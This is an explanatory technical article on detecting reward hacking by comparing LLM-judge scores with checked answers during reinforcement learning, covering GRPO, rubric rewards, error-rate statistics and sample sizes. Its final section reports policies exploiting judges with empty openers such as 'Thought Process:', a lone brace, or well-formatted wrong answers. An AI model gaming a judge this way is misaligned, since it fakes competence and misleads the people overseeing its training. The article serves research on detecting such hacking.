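# Disagreement between judge scores and verified correctness as a reward-hacking diagnostic

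## How judge scores and checked answers are combined in training

Developers often finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can score the response by comparing the model's answer with the known one. No such program exists for an essay or medical advice, so a second language model, the judge, scores the response. Some training runs use both methods, even on the same response.

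When answers have both a judge score and a correctness check, the trainer can count how often the judge gives high marks to a wrong answer or low marks to a correct one. This disagreement is a possible warning sign of reward hacking, in which the policy (the model in training) learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. It is unclear how reliable this sign is, since a judge and an answer key can also disagree for more ordinary reasons.

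### Learning from a group of responses

A reward means little on its own. A score of 0.6 may be good on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes the comparison among responses to the same prompt. The policy samples a group of G responses, each gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes a group advantage for each:

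$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token of a response gets that response's advantage. The update makes tokens more probable if their advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clip limits how far one update can move the policy, and many runs add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO runs tend to sample many more responses per prompt than earlier methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

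If the policy answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

If all four had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. Such groups are common even when the scoring is perfect, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Questions that the policy nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, have a small standard deviation and so produce large advantages. Some variants of GRPO drop the division for this reason.

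### The answer check and the judge

Checking a mathematical answer takes two steps, extraction and comparison. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal program for this. It extracts the last boxed expression in the response or, if there is none, the text after "final answer" or "answer". It returns 1 if this text matches the known answer character for character and 0 otherwise, so it rejects "0.5" when the known answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi describe better checkers that first normalize the notation, then allow a numerical tolerance or test for equality with symbolic algebra. For code, the check runs the program against unit tests, which are trial inputs with known outputs.

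An answer check can also give partial credit. *Spatial-Interactor* (2026), which trains a model on questions about physical space, lowers the reward for a numerical prediction in proportion to its relative error, so a prediction of 8 receives 0.8 when the correct answer is 10.

Most runs add a small format reward to keep answers readable by the checker. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this reward is 0.3 for an extractable answer, plus 0.2 if the response contains the word "Step" or "Therefore". The 0.2 is meant to encourage visible reasoning, but a policy can get it just by including one of those words.

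A judge usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or unmet. The standard way to turn the marks into one score is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it in this form (with the symbols changed slightly here):

$$S = \frac{\sum_k a_k c_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the weight of criterion k, and $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Their rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. An essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. A pitfall criterion, which is met when the response avoids the pitfall, weighs 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. An answer check is the special case where the only criterion is that the answer matches.

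Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This method had the best results overall, but nobody can see which criterion affected the score.

A judge with the reference answer in its prompt can spot a wrong answer by comparison, so its main task is to decide whether the two answers are equivalent. Without the reference, the judge has to solve the problem itself or go by how convincing the response looks. In a middle arrangement, a strong model uses the reference to write a rubric, and the judge gets the rubric but not the reference.

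Gunjal and colleagues compared these arrangements by training policies on medical prompts and testing them on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations. Reference answers helped both with plain ratings and with rubrics. When a judge gave a plain rating, the trained policy scored 23.9% if the judge had no reference answer and 31.7% if it had one to compare against. With rubrics, the policy scored 32.0% if they were written without reference answers and 35.9% if they were written with them. These scores measure the trained policies, so they are only indirect evidence of how often each judge was wrong.

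### The reward mix

Many published rewards are a weighted sum, or close to one:

$$R = w_v V + w_j S + w_f F$$

V is the result of the answer check, S is the judge's score and F is the format reward, each between 0 and 1. When the judge's weight $w_j$ is zero, this is ordinary training on checkable answers; *Spatial-Interactor* puts 0.9 on the task and 0.1 on the format. Other designs rely more on the judge. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the main term is a judge's comparison of the response with another response to the same prompt, and each checkable constraint adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

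The table below shows the four responses from earlier, of which only the first is correct. The judge scores are invented, and the weights are 0.5 for the answer check, 0.4 for the judge and 0.1 for the format.

| Response | V | S | F | R | Advantage, answer check alone | Advantage, full mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | +1.73 | +1.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.46 | −0.58 | +0.25 |
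| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 | −0.58 | −0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.14 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

Response 2 is wrong, but its high judge score turns its advantage positive, so the update will make that answer more likely. If response 1 had also been wrong, V would have been 0 in all four rows and the judge scores alone would have determined the ranking. Response 2 would then have received an advantage of +1.53, the same as the correct response gets in the table. This holds for any positive $w_j$, because the division cancels the weight.

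### Why judge an answer that a program can check

Despite that risk, judges are used on mathematics, usually because a correct final answer can follow bad reasoning and still get full reward from the answer check. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Asked to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, a model tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct pair with no derivation, tests it for n = 1 and declares it the only solution. When they made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with such "miracle steps", compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. They take this as a sign of memorized answers, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

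In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters and judged each reasoning step. Half of the solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step. In the solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, but the answer check gave no credit for them. A judge can give partial credit for such steps, which is most useful on hard problems where every response in the group fails and the answer check cannot rank them.

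Judging the reasoning seems to help. When Mang and colleagues replaced the answer reward with a rubric score, solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. The share of problems the model solved in a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, counting a problem as solved only if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which reasoning was sound, which is a weakness because it had also written the rubrics and graded the judge's training examples. However, Mang and colleagues checked its verdicts against human annotators and found good agreement and no bias toward the rubric-trained policy.

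The clearest published example of blending the two signals is *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 50,248 examples, each with about seven criteria, to train a model to answer questions about images. The reward gave the final answer and the rubric a weight of 0.5 each and added a format reward. A response that fell into one of the listed pitfalls lost its credit for both the answer and the rubric. The policy averaged 66.25 across four benchmark scores with the answer reward alone and 67.74 with the blend. The rubric may not account for all of this modest gain, because the two setups also used different batch sizes. The answer check is itself a language model that decides whether the extracted answer matches the reference, so V can also be wrong.

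A policy trained on a judge's plain rubric scores got stuck rewriting and rechecking its own steps in 48.1% of its responses on a 2025 competition set. The rubric rewarded this behavior. Xie and colleagues therefore normalize the answer reward and the rubric score separately and add the results, which they say removes any gain from gaming the rubric. That claim looks too strong, since the rubric score still counts toward the total and the looping only fell to 26.5%.

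### Reward hacking, and what an answer key makes visible

Reward hacking occurs when a proxy, the reward used in training, keeps rising while the true objective falls. Examples are older than language-model judges. In one boat-racing game, the trained boat went round in circles collecting bonus items and ignored the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

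Reassuring cases like the second rarely hold once all policies count, including those that sometimes act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is then safe only if one is constant or both rank every policy alike. No realistic judge meets that standard, so practically any judge is hackable in principle. A trainer therefore needs to know whether hacking is happening in a particular run.

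Also in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the failure unfolds. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

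$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), and α and β are fitted constants. They suggested reading the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy had exploited the proxy. The diagnostic discussed here is a descendant of that idea.

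A gap between the proxy score and the true score is weaker evidence of reward hacking than a fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues analyze a proxy that equals the true score plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise. If the true score and the noise are both normally distributed, and noise makes up half the proxy's variance, the true score rises only half as fast as the proxy. The gap widens even though the policy keeps improving and has not learned to exploit the proxy.

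Later definitions also differ on how far true reward must fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as beginning when further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves "reward hacking" for policies whose true reward ends up below that of the base policy, the initial policy used for comparison. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and then falls to 50% while the judge's score climbs throughout, the run is overoptimized by the first definition but does not count as reward hacking by the second. Exploitation, in which the policy has learned to produce responses that the judge rewards for reasons other than their quality, can start even earlier, while accuracy is still rising.

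Gao and colleagues could plot both curves because they had built the ground truth themselves. A trainer with an answer key can make a similar comparison with almost no extra computation, because the run already computes both V and S for each sampled response to a prompt with a known answer. A cutoff on S turns the judge's score into acceptance or rejection. The disagreements are then wrong answers that the judge accepts and correct answers that it rejects, and the trainer can track both across training steps. The two kinds need to be interpreted differently, however. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), for instance, prompts the judge to score the mathematical reasoning itself and not just the final answer. Such a judge is working as intended when it rejects a correct answer that came from a miracle step.

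## Measuring the disagreement

The measurement starts from a log that records the training step, a prompt identifier, the result of the answer check and the judge's score for each sampled response. The log must keep the check result and the judge's score separate, because a trainer who stores only the blended reward cannot recover them later. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) kept such a log while training models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task for which a program can compute the exact quality of an explanation. They used an imperfect score as the reward and had the program compute the exact score for every response.

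### Filling the two-by-two table

A judge that answers yes or no sorts the responses by itself, but a graded score needs a threshold. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts about their answers to school mathematics problems and counted a score of 0.5 or more as acceptance. Other thresholds are just as defensible, and a stricter one rewards fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports this trade-off in training on factual questions. With one judge at its default threshold, training replaced the model's original answer with a rewarded wrong one on 19.4% of questions, while correct answers were denied a reward on only 0.1%. At the strictest threshold, the rewarded wrong answers fell to 0.8%, but the correct answers denied a reward rose to 23.3%.

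*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing the threshold that best separates the two classes on labeled data, then measuring the error rates on a different labeled set so that they are not biased in the judge's favor. The threshold should stay fixed during a run, because refitting it at every checkpoint hides part of the drift that the log is meant to show.

With the threshold set, every response falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented batch of 1,000 responses:

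| | Correct by the answer check | Wrong by the answer check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 540 | 120 |
| Judge rejects | 60 | 280 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 120 of 400, or 30%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 60 of 600, or 10%. The judge accepts 66% of all answers, but only 60% are correct, so the judge-truth gap (acceptance rate minus accuracy) is 6 points.

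Publications use the same names for fractions with different denominators. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with a panel of stronger models, criterion by criterion. For GPT-4o-mini on medical rubrics, it reports 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These add up to 100%, so the 10.3% is a share of all judgments. If the panel had rejected 40% of the criteria, the false-positive rate in the sense used here would be about 26%. In the invented batch, dividing by the whole batch would turn the 30% false-positive rate into 12%.

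The Youden index combines the two error rates as $J = 1 - f - m$, where f is the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. For the batch above, J is 0.6. Collot and colleagues point out that if the error rates stay the same, a judge's acceptance rate changes by J times the change in accuracy. A 10-point rise in accuracy would therefore raise this judge's acceptance rate by only 6 points.

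*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how J affects GRPO training when a yes-or-no reward sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. For a given prompt, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At the rates in the table, that is 0.6/0.474, or about 1.27. Training therefore favors correct answers when J is positive and wrong ones when it is negative. However, the analysis assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a prompt. If 10 of the 400 wrong answers share a phrase that the judge always accepts, they hardly affect J, but the policy can learn to produce that phrase.

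### Graded scores without a threshold

A single threshold misses changes in score that don't cross it. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.45 is still rejected, though it may now outrank others in its group. One remedy is the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes all thresholds in one number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

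Arunkumar and colleagues use selection error, the chance that the judge scores the worse of two responses higher, again with ties counting half. It also works when true quality is a matter of degree, as it is for their explanations. When responses are either correct or wrong, selection error is one minus the AUC for the same set of pairs. In the earlier example of four responses, the judge ranked one of the three wrong answers above the correct one, so the selection error is 0.33. For a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, selection error is (f + m)/2, or 0.2 in the batch of 1,000.

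Ranking matters because the group advantage does not depend on the overall level of the scores. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) proves that advantages within a group always have the same order as the rewards. A judge that adds 0.2 to every score therefore changes nothing in the update. One run by Arunkumar and colleagues is consistent with this. Their language-model judge gave the starting policy 0.884 when its true score was 0.731, but the judge's selection error was only 0.09. The policy trained on it ended at 0.865, about the same as the 0.871 average of policies trained on the exact score. A reward that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than a coin toss, because both good and bad explanations named the right decision.

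For the same reason, both responses in a pair should come from the same prompt. Suppose a judge scores the correct answer 0.5 and the wrong answer 0.3 on one prompt, and 0.9 and 0.7 on another. It ranks the correct answer higher on both prompts. But if the four responses are pooled, one of the four correct-wrong pairs is in the wrong order, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts one of the two wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 50%.

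Ties should be counted separately from selection error. A judge that gives every response the same score and a judge that scores at random both have a selection error of 0.5, but the first produces no update and the second produces a noisy one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore tracks the share of response pairs with identical rewards and the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward.

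Selection error also misses groups with no correct answer, because they contain no correct-wrong pair to compare. In these groups, the judge alone decides which answer to reinforce. Logging the number of groups in which every accepted response is wrong can cover this case. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made this count for code, training small models against a test suite with about three tests per task and checking answers with roughly a hundred further tests per task. In 12% to 14% of groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was wrong.

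### What the judge-truth gap can hide

The gap is the easiest of these numbers to plot, and it follows from the others. Let a be accuracy. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so its acceptance rate is

$$p = a(1 - m) + (1 - a)f$$

Subtracting a from both sides gives the identity that Zhou uses:

$$\text{gap} = p - a = (1 - a)f - am$$

The gap is thus the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected. For the batch of 1,000 it is 0.12 − 0.06, or 0.06. Because the two kinds of error cancel, a gap of zero does not mean that the judge is accurate. The gap also depends on accuracy, which can change while the judge's behavior stays the same. Two invented runs show both problems:

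| | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Gap | Youden index | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, early | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Run 1, late | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 13% |
| Run 2, early | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 8% |
| Run 2, late | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 25% |

In run 1 the judge's false-positive rate rises by half, but the gap stays at zero. The Youden index barely moves, because the false-negative rate falls by almost as much as the false-positive rate rises. In run 2 the judge's error rates do not change, but the gap grows by 12 points. The gap equals f − (f + m)a, so at these rates each 10-point fall in accuracy adds 4 points to it. A trainer who watched only the gap would miss the change in run 1 and might suspect exploitation in run 2. Plotting the two error rates separately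 avoids both mistakes.

High accuracy also limits how large the gap can get. Zhou notes that it can never exceed 1 − a, even if the judge accepts every wrong answer. At 90% accuracy, the gap can be at most 10 points, so a small gap is weak evidence that the judge is sound.

The last column of the table is another popular measure, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\frac{(1 - a)f}{(1 - a)f + a(1 - m)}$$

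The share of the judge's approvals that are wrong measures how far a trainer can rely on them, but it depends heavily on how often the model's answers are correct. In run 1 this share falls while the false-positive rate rises, and in run 2 it triples although the judge is unchanged. Collot and colleagues give an example from safety testing, in which a judge looks for violations that occur in 8.3% of responses. The judge finds 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses, yet 68% of its flags are wrong because harmless responses are so much more common. The same problem arises when a judge scores answers to very hard problems, because few of those answers are correct.

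The share of accepted answers that are right is not a substitute for accuracy, because it leaves out rejected answers. In Zhang's main experiment, 82% of the rewarded programs also passed the larger set of tests, but only 50.0% of all programs passed both suites. In a parallel run that used the larger set for reward, 50.4% of the programs passed that set. Mahmoud and colleagues use a variant of the wrong share that counts only newly credited rubric criteria.

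The identity can also run backward. Solving it for accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{p - f}{1 - f - m}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for correcting judge-based test scores. Both f and m can change during training, so measuring them once and then estimating accuracy from the acceptance rate alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose the rates came from the batch of 1,000, and training then raised the false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.5 while accuracy stayed at 60%. The acceptance rate would rise to 0.74, and the formula with the old rates would put accuracy at 73%, showing a 13-point improvement when accuracy had not changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyzes this problem for rates measured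 on one model and reused for another, and finds that the error grows in proportion to 1/J, so the same change in rates causes a larger error when the judge barely separates correct answers from wrong ones.

### Which responses to count

Error rates must therefore be measured on the current policy's own responses. Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for reporting both rates, measured on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, with intervals and the share of invalid responses.

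The training batch already contains many such responses, but its prompts differ from step to step, so a batch of harder problems can change the rates by itself. Some training methods also discard groups in which every response received the same reward, so the log should record responses before that filter. Otherwise, when the judge supplies the whole reward, the count omits a group of eight wrong answers if the judge accepted them all.

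A fixed set of held-out prompts requires extra sampling but makes checkpoints comparable. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) paused training every 10 steps and had the policy answer the same 100 problems twice. They counted the outputs that were wrong, accepted by the judge and dominated by one of 14 known tricks, such as a lone opening brace in place of an answer. Their rate is a share of all 200 outputs, so it also falls when the policy gets fewer problems wrong. A run can use both the training batch, for volume, and the held-out set, to confirm that a change is not due to the prompts.

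Another choice is whether the judge sees the known answer. Zhou kept it out of every judge prompt, so the answer check was independent evidence. If the judge sees a reference answer that is wrong, it and the answer check both reject the same correct response, and the log records agreement. Measuring disagreement is still useful when the judge has the reference. The judges that Lyu and colleagues tested compared answers with a reference, and one still accepted the lone brace as correct on 63% of problems. The safest rule is to give the judge the same prompt and information in the measurement as in training, because seeing the answer changes its error rate.

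Unparsed answers cause more trouble than one would expect from their number. A checker that finds no final answer may mark the response wrong, or it may return no verdict, which drops the response from the table. Dropping such responses would have removed the exploitation that Lyu and colleagues were looking for, because none of the 14 tricks contains a boxed answer. Missing verdicts can also make a checker look better than it is. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared several rule-based checkers with human labels. One that handles only plain numbers was 98.2% accurate, but it returned verdicts on only 30.9% of the responses. A cruder text comparison covered all of them and was 89.5% accurate.

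Judges can also fail to return a readable verdict. In Zhou's study of code, the gap for a single sampled program was 0.275 counting only readable verdicts and 0.20 counting every program. A third row in the table, for responses without an extractable answer, shows readers which responses are being counted. The trainer can then report the false-positive rate with and without that row. The grading prompt in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) already uses separate labels for "no extractable answer" and for an extracted answer that is wrong.

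The measured disagreement also depends on whether the answer check contributes to the reward. Zhou, like Lyu and colleagues, used the check only for measurement. In a reward mix with weights of 0.5 for the answer check and 0.4 for the judge, a wrong answer with a perfect judge score still gets a lower reward than a correct answer that the judge scores at zero, provided both are well formatted. Training therefore tends to remove the errors counted in the table, even if the judge is as easy to fool as before. In Zhou's control run, which is the extreme case, the reward was exact match instead of the judge's verdict, and the gap changed by less than 0.01. When the judge supplied the reward, its pass rate rose by 0.14 with no gain in accuracy.

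A low false-positive count in a mixed run is thus weak evidence about how the policy behaves on prompts without a known answer, where only the judge's score counts. Leaving the answer check out of the reward on a random subset of the checkable prompts, and computing the rates there, might reduce this problem. The policy still learns from the answer check on the other prompts, so this probably removes only part of the suppression.

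Finally, the correctness check itself needs to be audited. Lyu and colleagues compared theirs with blind hand labels on 200 responses. It matched on 195, and the five mismatches were all correct answers that the model had not put in a box. Zhang's check did worse. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests, only 47.6% were confirmed as wrong. Most of the others had failed because of defective tests, invalid test inputs, differences in convention or time limits. Without the audit, the measured false-positive rate would have been about twice the real one.

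### How many wrong answers a comparison needs

The false-positive rate uses only wrong answers, so a large batch may contain little evidence about it. To compare two periods of training, the trainer can use the standard approximation for two proportions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, has a function for this kind of calculation. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each period needs

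$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 wrong answers per period. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would require about 3,800. Collecting 200 wrong answers takes 500 responses at 60% accuracy and 2,000 at 90%, so the measurement gets less precise as the policy improves.

Very small counts are easy to overinterpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared six judges with human labels on 100 responses from each of two stages and found no false positives. If 50 of the 100 responses in a stage were wrong, a judge with a true false-positive rate of nearly 6% would still produce no false positives about one time in twenty.

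The formula also assumes that answers are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. If the judge accepts one wrong answer to a problem, it will often accept the next one, which may be nearly identical. For groups of k responses with correlation ρ between their errors, the required sample size is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 in nearly 25,000 groups of eight. This gives a design effect of 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7, so a group of eight carries as much information as 1.7 independent responses. The required sample therefore increases from 200 wrong answers to about 940.

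Xin's figure is only an illustration here, because it describes rule-based checkers, not judges. It also varies widely, from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for answers with square roots. Part of it reflects differences between problems. If a checker fails often on some problems and rarely on others, errors cluster by group even when they are independent within each problem. The factor of 4.7 applies in full only when all eight answers are wrong, since correct ones do not enter the false-positive rate. Ignoring the clustering can still greatly understate the uncertainty. Zhang's 47.6% would have a margin of about 2 points if the 2,821 programs were independent, but resampling whole tasks gave an interval from 36% to 61%.

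In a run with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt at each step, collecting 940 wrong answers takes about nine steps at 60% accuracy and 37 at 90%. On a held-out set, the trainer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of responses by using more prompts with fewer responses each. With two responses per prompt and the same correlation, the design effect is only 1.53. Reusing the same prompts at each checkpoint makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise still, because stable differences between prompts largely cancel.

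Frequent checks produce more false alarms. Even if nothing changes, thirty comparisons at the 5% level will produce one or two on average. This is one reason to require, as Lyu and colleagues do, that a rise persist over two consecutive evaluations.

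## Training runs in which the disagreement exposed an exploited judge

Four published experiments show what these measurements look like when a policy exploits its judge. In the two from 2025, the policies stopped answering the questions, which anyone reading a few responses would have noticed. The exploits in the two from 2026 are harder to spot. One policy put wrong answers into tidy formatting, and the other learned to write wrong answers that look right.

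### Collapse onto empty openers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a case discovered by accident during a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The run used REINFORCE with four responses per prompt. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, the response and the reference answer and replied yes or no. Early in training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short, while the KL divergence from the starting model surged.

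On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The rest were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. None of them gives an answer, so an answer check would have put accuracy at zero and the judge-truth gap near 0.9. In this case, the collapse was visible from the length curve alone.

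Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, as responses to five benchmarks. The judge from the collapsed run accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but it still matters that testing accuracy on normal responses did not reveal the problem. On 500 such responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect).

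Their explanation is that a large judge may solve the question itself and then compare its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut its false-positive rate on the ten strings from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On a set of open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the full explanation.

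They also fine-tuned new judges on 20,000 extra examples, each consisting of only the first sentence of a solution, labeled "wrong". These judges accepted almost none of the ten strings. They did not train a policy against the new judges, so it is unknown whether a policy would have found another string that the judges would accept.

### A fine-tuned judge and a lone brace

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that when rule-based checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. To reduce these false rejections, they had a language model recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, this hybrid reward raised the policy's best average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

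The trouble began when they fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 graded examples. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but it did worse as a reward, with a best average of 55.6. At each checkpoint, they had the policy answer 1,000 training questions and asked GPT-4o to grade the answers. The training reward tracked these grades until about step 450 of GRPO. Then the reward rose sharply, and toward the end of the run GPT-4o's grades fell steeply.

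The same judge failed on two other datasets. The reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at about step 400 on a second mathematics set and at about step 200 on general science questions, with a gap of roughly 0.2. The policy trained on science scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science benchmark, down from 36.4% before training. A policy trained with the rules alone scored 41.4%.

Most of the exploits were a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish. In one example, the reference answer is 0.3 and the policy outputs only an opening brace. In its written reasoning, the judge interprets the brace as the set {0.3}, treats a one-element set as equivalent to its element, and accepts the answer. Giving the judge the reference answer did not prevent this error, because the judge used it to fill in the number missing from the response.

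GPT-4o is also a judge, so its grades need checking too. Huang and colleagues compared them with human labels on 1,000 ordinary responses and found a kappa of 0.93. That result does not establish how well GPT-4o grades gibberish, and Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes accepts empty openers. But the exploit cannot have inflated GPT-4o's grades much in this run, because both the grades and benchmark accuracy fell as the exploit spread.

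An alternative judge, xVerify, is a discriminative verifier, which outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. With xVerify in the hybrid reward, the gap between reward and GPT-4o's grades never exceeded 0.004. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate. The evidence is a single run, last measured at step 550, only 100 steps after the other judge failed.

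### Wrong answers in better formatting

By 2026 the exploits looked more like real answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports one from a sweep of 16 GRPO runs, which combined four base models with four reward mixes to teach models when to decline a question. In the run that went wrong, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o compared each response with the known answer, using a long grading prompt with many worked examples, and the policy received 1 for "correct" and 0 for anything else.

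Judged accuracy on HotpotQA stayed near 30% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the policy never trained on, it rose from about 5% to about 95%. A model with 4 billion parameters does not suddenly learn thousands of obscure facts from unrelated questions, so Su checked whether the responses contained the known answers.

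On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its significant words. Su's summary calls the 6.7% a share of the accepted responses, but the detailed results show that it is a share of all 150. Among the accepted responses, 85% lacked the reference. Converting the published percentages back to counts gives the two-by-two table for this policy and for the untrained model:

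| | Untrained: has the reference | Untrained: lacks it | Trained: has the reference | Trained: lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 7 | 1 | 7 | 40 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 137 | 3 | 100 |

After training, the judge still accepted seven responses that contained the reference answer, but the number it accepted without the reference answer rose from one to 40. This raised the false-positive rate from under 1% to 29%. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the responses, while 16.0% contained the reference answer.

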